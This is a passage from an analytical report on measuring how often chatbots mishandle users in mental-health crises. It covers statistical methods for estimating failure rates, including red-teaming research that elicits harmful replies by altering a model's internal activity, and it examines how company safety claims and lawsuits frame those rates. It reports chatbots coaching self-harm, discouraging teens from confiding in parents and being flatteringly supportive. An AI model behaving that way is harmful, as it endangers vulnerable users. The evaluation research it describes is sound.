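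Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of replies, sᵢ is 1 if reply i passes and 0 if it fails, and s̄ is the pass rate. The sum covers every pair of different replies from the same conversation, counted in both orders. A pair adds to the error if both replies pass or both fail, and reduces it if one passes and the other fails. If failures are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel. If all the replies in each conversation pass or fail together, each conversation counts as a single observation.

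Suppose testers grade 100 conversations of 20 replies each and find that 9.9% of the replies fail, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on self-harm. Treating all 2,000 replies as independent gives a 95% interval of 8.6% to 11.2%. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.3, roughly GPT-5.4's in the medication test, the interval widens to 6.5% to 13.3%. The 2,000 replies then provide about as much information as 300 independent ones.

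Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another. The right correction for safety tests could fall inside or outside this range, so testers have to calculate it from their own data. The calculation isn't hard. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free software library for it and describes every statistical routine in the library as decades old.

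Grading whole conversations avoids the problem but leaves fewer observations. Anthropic's score of 60% for Claude Fable 5.1 in simulated conversations had a margin of error of 14 percentage points, about what 50 conversations would give. If some users contribute several conversations, testers should cluster by user, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. The formula also needs many clusters with failures, so its margin of error is unreliable if only two or three users have any.

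Testers can recover some precision by running two models on the same cases and analysing the difference on each case, as Miller recommends. If the models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. The method works well for fixed dialogues. With simulated users, the two conversations may soon diverge, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

### Oversampling the riskiest conversations

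A company can find more failures with the same amount of reading if it oversamples the conversations likely to contain them, then corrects its estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 failures, and a detector marks 10,000 conversations as risky, which contain 90 of the failures. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations at random, they will find about one failure. If they instead read 5,000 of the risky conversations and 5,000 of the rest, they will find about 45. Because they read half of the risky group, they double the number found there and estimate that the group contains 90 failures.

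The estimate is much weaker for the other 990,000 conversations. The reviewers will probably find no failures in the 5,000 of these that they read, but the group could still contain nearly 600. If they do find one, they must count it 198 times, which more than triples the total estimate. Oversampling therefore gives a precise figure for the kinds of risk that the detector recognises, but very little information about other kinds.

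Testers can apply the same idea to the model's replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a particular prompt. The researchers made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collected replies from that version, and weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

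This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would contain no failures 95% of the time at that rate. The researchers also showed that testing each prompt once isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

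Small changes in wording also had a large effect. When the researchers asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful reply at about one in a million, but for one rewording of the question it was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the risk when a user asks in a slightly different way.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which usually only the company that built it has. It also depends on the grader, whose mistakes could easily outnumber failures that happen once in 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single prompts. They propose extending it to conversations with a simulated user, but that would require multiplying together the weights for successive replies. If the weight for each reply varied between a half and two, the weight for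 a 20-reply conversation could be anything from about a millionth to about a million, and a handful of conversations could determine the estimate.

### Estimating the worst cases from a sample

A tail average, the average harm among the worst-affected users, is harder to estimate than an ordinary average because it depends on so few people. In the example where 100 of 100,000 users receive every failure, the worst-affected 0.1% have 100 failures each. A random sample of 10,000 users should include about ten of those people, and the worst-affected 0.1% of the sample is also ten people. If the sample includes only six of them, the estimated tail average is 60. Samples with more than ten don't make up for this, because the estimate can't exceed 100, so it would be about 88 on average.

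Grading errors can push the estimate the other way. If testers use scores to pick the worst-affected users, they will tend to pick people whose conversations the grader judged too harshly. To fix this, testers could have someone else regrade those users' conversations and report only the new scores. A company could avoid sampling error by running its detector on every user's conversations, but the detector would still make mistakes.

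The worst case in a test is sometimes much milder than the worst case that will occur among millions of users. One way to extrapolate from the test is extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer, then converted it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. In one common kind of distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score increases, once scores are high enough. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores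 in a small test and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

Forecasts of the risk for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Forecasts for the single riskiest prompt, across all the prompt-set sizes tested, were that close 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. In a smaller experiment that looked for useful instructions in whole replies, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

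Even a forecast that could be off by a factor of ten might help a company decide whether to release a model. It would be much less useful to the public, because a forecast of 1,000 people affected a week could mean 100 or 10,000, which are very different problems.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts only for sets of prompts up to about 1,000 times as large as their test set. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, about 20 million times the size of a 900-prompt test. The researchers expect their method to work at that scale, but they haven't shown that it does. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, but people may ask for new things when a new model comes out, and someone trying to get round the safeguards will change tactics.

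The method would be harder to apply to the cases that prompted this dispute. Extrapolation works if the worst cases are more extreme versions of the bad ones in the test. A person who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day during a manic episode may behave so differently from other users that no curve fitted to data from those users would predict what happens.

### Simulated users and real ones

A company can simulate as many conversations as it can pay for, but more conversations reduce only the random error in the estimated failure rate. If simulated users reveal their suicidal thoughts more plainly than real people do, a million simulations will give a very precise estimate that is still wrong for real people.

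Converting a test result into a real-world rate also requires a prevalence estimate, and any error in that estimate changes the rate by the same proportion. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of simulated users who have delusions. If 0.07% of real users have similar delusions, a chatbot with as many weekly users as ChatGPT fails about 63,000 people a week. If the real share is 0.014%, as in the earlier example of a slightly miscalibrated detector, it fails about 12,600.

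### Privacy and the people who read conversations

Checking a detector requires someone to read private conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Users may object to people reading their conversations even if it makes the product safer, and some may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would change what the company is trying to measure.

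Asking for consent, as in the Ash study, is fairer but can bias the results. If people in crisis are half as likely to agree as everyone else, an audit will find only about half the true rate of crises. A company could estimate this bias by comparing how often its automated system flags people who agreed and people who didn't, without anyone reading the second group's messages.

A company also has to search for the specific harm it wants to measure. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not at first see how many disturbing conversations there were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or distress.

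Reviewers are also scarce. In August 2025, OpenAI said a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

A shortage of reviewers is a serious obstacle to helping people, but it is a smaller obstacle to measurement and a poor excuse for not publishing a failure rate. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.35 million people a week who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers, before counting false alarms. To estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to such people, OpenAI could review a random sample of 2,000 of them, which would take one reviewer about four weeks.

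The longest conversations are the exception. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to a million words, which would take someone about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers could read a random selection of passages from each long conversation, but they might miss the point where the conversation went wrong.

### Following one person over time

Linking conversations from the same person can change what counts as a failure. The Ash audit had three failures when counted by conversation. However, the user who promised to contact someone received a crisis number two sessions later, and the user whom Ash helped through an urge to self-harm had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days afterwards. If a company instead checked whether each person had received crisis resources within a week before or after the conversation, the case of the user who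 wrote "SH" might be the only remaining failure.

Linking conversations can also reveal risks that no single conversation shows. OpenAI now uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise such risks, but only for self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so this kind of memory need not make ordinary chats worse.

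Even the company can't always tell which conversations come from the same person. Someone may use two accounts, share one with a relative or move to a rival chatbot. If a user splits their conversations between two accounts, each account will look less worrying than the two combined, and a measure of repeated failures may miss that person.

The company rarely learns what happened after a distressed user stopped writing. The user may have recovered, gone to hospital, switched to another chatbot or died. We would not know that one of the three Ash users felt better if they had not left a comment.

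Linking chat records to death records would help, but deaths are so rare that a study would have to be very large. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and that using one raises this to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need to follow about 16 million users and 16 million similar non-users for a year. They could study far fewer people if they concentrated on those already at high risk, where deaths are more common. But they would then need a comparison group at equally high risk, and they couldn't use chat records to find one among people who never used a chatbot.

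## Whether companies' public safety claims mislead

A company can publish only accurate figures about its chatbot and still give the public a false idea of the risk, because it chooses which figure goes in the headline and far more people read the headline than the footnotes.

### Three measures of one update

OpenAI began its announcement of 27 October 2025 by saying that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour "by 65-80%". Further down the page, OpenAI gave three sets of results, each with its own starting point:

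| | Faulty replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Share passing an automated test, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 replies) | 50% and 97% |

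The headline comes from the first column, which OpenAI estimated from real conversations. The clinicians' ratings and the automated test scores are both based on replies to deliberately difficult conversations, so the score of 27% doesn't mean ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of real conversations about mental health.

The test score's rise from 27% to 92%, a gain of 65 percentage points, is easily confused with the 65% reduction measured in real use, but the two are unrelated. Failures on the test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 90%. OpenAI could have put that figure in its headline but chose the less flattering one from real use.

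The clinicians' results are harder to reconcile with the headline. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining non-ideal responses, the new model should have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found 39% fewer. The difficulty of their cases doesn't obviously explain the gap, since automated grading showed a bigger improvement on difficult cases than OpenAI found in real use. The clinicians may have objected to replies that the automated grader accepted.

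OpenAI attributed the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, whereas the clinicians judged only the model's replies. A headline of "39-52% fewer, according to clinicians" would have been as accurate as the one OpenAI used and would have given most readers a more modest impression of the update.

### "Extremely rare" and over a million people

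In the same announcement, OpenAI called conversations that involve psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare" and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. At that size, 0.15% is 1.2 million people, so the claim that over a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide is based on the same estimate.

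Both descriptions are defensible. A conversation picked at random would almost never be one of these, but a crisis service would have to plan for a city's worth of people every week. OpenAI called these conversations "extremely rare" but published shares of users and messages, not of conversations, so readers couldn't check the phrase against a number.

In medicine leaflets, European drug regulators define a "rare" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and a "very rare" one as affecting fewer. On that scale, explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, at 1 in 667 ChatGPT users, would count as "uncommon", the category above "rare".

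### How people read risks

Medical researchers have tested the effect of these choices for decades. In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk*, Malenka and colleagues (1993) asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs, one described by its relative reduction in risk and the other by its absolute reduction. About 57% chose the drug described in relative terms, and 15% chose the other. In *Does the frame affect the picture?*, a New Zealand survey by Sarfati and colleagues (1998), 80% of people said they would accept a cancer screening test when its benefit was given in relative terms, but only 53% did when the same benefit was given in absolute terms.

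Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*. People found relative reductions more persuasive than absolute ones and thought they were larger, but understood them no better. None of this research concerned chatbots, but "65-80% fewer" is a relative reduction, the kind of figure that misled people in these experiments, and OpenAI gave no absolute rate with it.

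Large counts can mislead in the other direction. *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) found that people rated a disease that killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. "Over a million people" probably alarms readers more than "0.15%" for the same reason.

Even the word "rare" may not reassure people. For *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004), Knapp, Raynor and Berry told some patients that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect of their medicine and gave others the actual figure, 0.04%. The first group put the chance at 18% on average and the second at about 2%. A company that wants people to understand how small a risk is would do better to give the number.

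### Safety summaries and a 50% improvement

In May 2026 OpenAI announced changes meant to address risks that become clear only over time, a problem the Raine case had made famous. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two of them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier parts of a conversation change the meaning of a later request. It also introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

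A safety summary is a short factual note about something a user wrote earlier. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. Suppose someone writes on Monday about wanting to die, then opens a new conversation on Wednesday with an ordinary-looking question about medicines. With the note, ChatGPT can recognise that the question may be dangerous, withhold details and steer the person towards help. OpenAI says it uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and not to personalise ordinary chats.

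This is a sensible response to a real weakness, but OpenAI's evidence for it is hard to interpret. In long single conversations, OpenAI reports, "safe-response performance improved by 50%" on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. When the risk was spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rate for any of these. An improvement of 50% could describe very different results:

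| What "improved by 50%" might mean | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses became half as common again | 20% | 30% |
| Safe responses became half as common again | 60% | 90% |
| The share of safe responses rose by 50 percentage points | 40% | 90% |
| The share of unsafe responses halved | 90% | 95% |

A model that responds safely 30% of the time is alarming even on a hard test, while one that does so 95% of the time may be very good.

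OpenAI's wording best fits the meaning in the first two rows. If that is what it meant, we can work out minimum failure rates for the earlier responses, which OpenAI didn't publish. Since no score can exceed 100%, the starting rate of safe responses in the suicide and self-harm tests was at most two thirds, so at least a third of the earlier responses were not the safe ones OpenAI wanted. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 Instant had been failing at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm tests that ran across several conversations. OpenAI designed these tests to be challenging, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower. But a reader who saw only the improvements would be unlikely to realize how poor the earlier scores were.

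OpenAI also reported that, over more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contained a small error, or that one in six was completely wrong and the rest were perfect. A badly wrong summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal for as long as OpenAI kept it. The scores cover only summaries that the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have.

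By September 2026 OpenAI was making its headline claims without percentages. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and says it applies boundaries for under-18s "more consistently". The figures are in the system card.

### A score of 98.7% and an "unacceptable risk"

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm in the company's under-18 tests. On 7 October the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute said ChatGPT had missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals its testers thought necessary.

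The two findings are compatible because the two tests measured different things. A reply that sympathises with a desperate teenager but never mentions outside help might pass OpenAI's test, but the institute would count it as a missed referral. The institute largely agrees with OpenAI on the question OpenAI tested. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

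The Youth AI Safety Institute also gives its worst findings the most weight when it combines its results. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the institute rates each harm by likelihood and severity. A severe harm counts as a "high" risk even if it is unlikely, and as "unacceptable" if it is infrequent. The institute does not average its scores on eight principles, because strengths in some areas would then offset life-or-death failures in others. It also considers how many young people are exposed, so a more popular product can get a worse rating for the same failure rate.

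ChatGPT received ratings of "unacceptable" on two of the eight principles, "high" on four and "moderate" on two. An average would have hidden the two "unacceptable" ratings. ChatGPT also fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five "Red Lines", its term for harms such as facilitating suicide or reinforcing delusions.

A parent can't turn the rating into a probability because the institute attaches no numbers to words like "infrequent". It says its ratings reflect the judgement of its staff and advisers, not a formula. Its testers also wrote the prompts, so "more than one in four" doesn't measure how often real teenagers in crisis go without a referral.

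The institute's claim that some protections got worse under ChatGPT for Teens is weaker still. The institute ran the same prompts in July and early August and again after the launch on 18 August, and called this a natural experiment. But OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, which may account for some of the difference.

OpenAI disputes the results, saying that many of the tests of parental alerts took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute's testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on a long history. OpenAI's explanation could also account for that result, because those older accounts might have had time to finish linking. The testers could check this by linking new accounts, waiting two days and repeating the conversations.

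On missed referrals, OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s. The company again reported an improvement without giving a starting rate. The increase could mean that ChatGPT was recognising more crises, but also that more teenagers were using it or that more of them were in distress.

The institute has interests of its own, since its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. It rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate" risk, but it gave OpenAI's ChatGPT its worst rating, so the funding evidently didn't secure OpenAI a favorable one.

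### Claims by Google and Anthropic

When Common Sense Media rated Gemini "high risk", Google gave the public less to check than OpenAI, which had published percentages that outsiders could criticize. Google said it had policies and safeguards for users under 18, tested them by trying to provoke failures, and consulted outside experts, according to *Google Gemini rated high risk for kids and teens*. It admitted that some responses had failed and said it had added protections, but also suggested that Common Sense Media might have tested features that under-18s can't access. Google's response didn't include enough information to work out how often Gemini fails.

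Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1, tested without a system prompt, scored 99.30% on single messages about suicide and self-harm and 60% in simulated conversations. An advertisement that cited only the first score would have been accurate but badly misleading.

### The lawsuits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's consumer protection law. Under that law, an act or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A company that knew or should have known it was deceiving people can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

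Florida opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website that calls the product "built with safety in mind", according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), and replies, "Not so." The complaint then calls several kinds of statement deceptive:

- Assurances that ChatGPT is safe to use, including OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission".
- The claim that OpenAI tests its models adequately. Florida alleges that it evaluated GPT-4o in one week instead of the months required.
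- Advertising that presents ChatGPT as able to handle complex tasks, when OpenAI knows that it often gives false information.
- ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language, which Florida says misrepresents it as having human characteristics.

It also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about the dangers, especially to children.

Florida's deception case doesn't mention the 65-80% reduction or any other figure from October 2025. A court could therefore rule on every statement the state challenges without deciding whether a relative reduction can mislead. The law seems broad enough to cover such a claim, since a percentage reduction without a starting rate omits important information. OpenAI would presumably point to its published caveats, but Florida's courts give weight to federal interpretations of deception, under which fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline.

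OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to its safety work, while acknowledging that this "will not bring a child back" (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI had deceived anyone (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

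Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October under their own consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents.

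OpenAI answered that it already had protections for children, would keep improving them, and wanted rules for the whole industry. It also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

Average usage time is weak evidence against allegations about the heaviest users. Suppose that 1% of teenage users spend 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, the figure the Raines give for their son. If the other 99% average just under 13 minutes, the overall average is under 15 minutes. The figure for learning and productivity is also weak evidence, because a teenager who does homework with ChatGPT may also confide in it. Adam Raine's parents say he began by using it for schoolwork.

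### The companies' defence

OpenAI can fairly say that it published most of the information its critics use. The October announcement included the clinicians' lower figures and warned about the limits of its estimates and test scores. Anyone who read the whole page would have known that the headline figure was one of several measures.

OpenAI also disclosed the figures voluntarily, and a company that publishes nothing avoids headlines about a million suicidal users. Disclosure carries legal risk too. To show that OpenAI knew of the dangers, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. It also quotes OpenAI's admission in 2025 that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A cautious lawyer might well advise other companies against publishing similar warnings or admissions.

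But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to disclose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Raicu, warned that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively" on them. OpenAI published a 65% reduction in faulty replies after its October update, but not the rates before and after, which it must have estimated to calculate the reduction. The caveats can help readers avoid over-interpreting the published figures, but readers still don't have those rates.

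Companies have a real reason to stay silent if they risk being punished for disclosure, but that risk is also the best argument for compulsory reporting. If every company had to publish the same figures, an honest company would no longer look like the only one with a problem.

### What the law makes companies count

California has partly done this. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, which probably includes ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data.

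The only number the law requires is how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The operator must also describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways. It doesn't have to report how many users received referrals, how many needed one and didn't get it, or how often the chatbot gave a dangerous reply.

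A count of referrals is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each counted as a referral, he alone would have added more to the total than 100 people referred once each. A company whose detector missed half of all crises would report about half as many referrals as it should, and might appear to have fewer users in trouble. The count also rises as a chatbot gains users. Dividing it by the number of users who showed signs of suicidal intent would be more informative, but SB 243 doesn't require that figure.

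New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. It doesn't require them to publish any figures.

The European Union's AI Act requires reporting that comes closer to measuring harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to regulators, including deaths and serious damage to health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. But these reports don't go to the public, and a developer can report a death only if it learns of it and has reason to think its model contributed.
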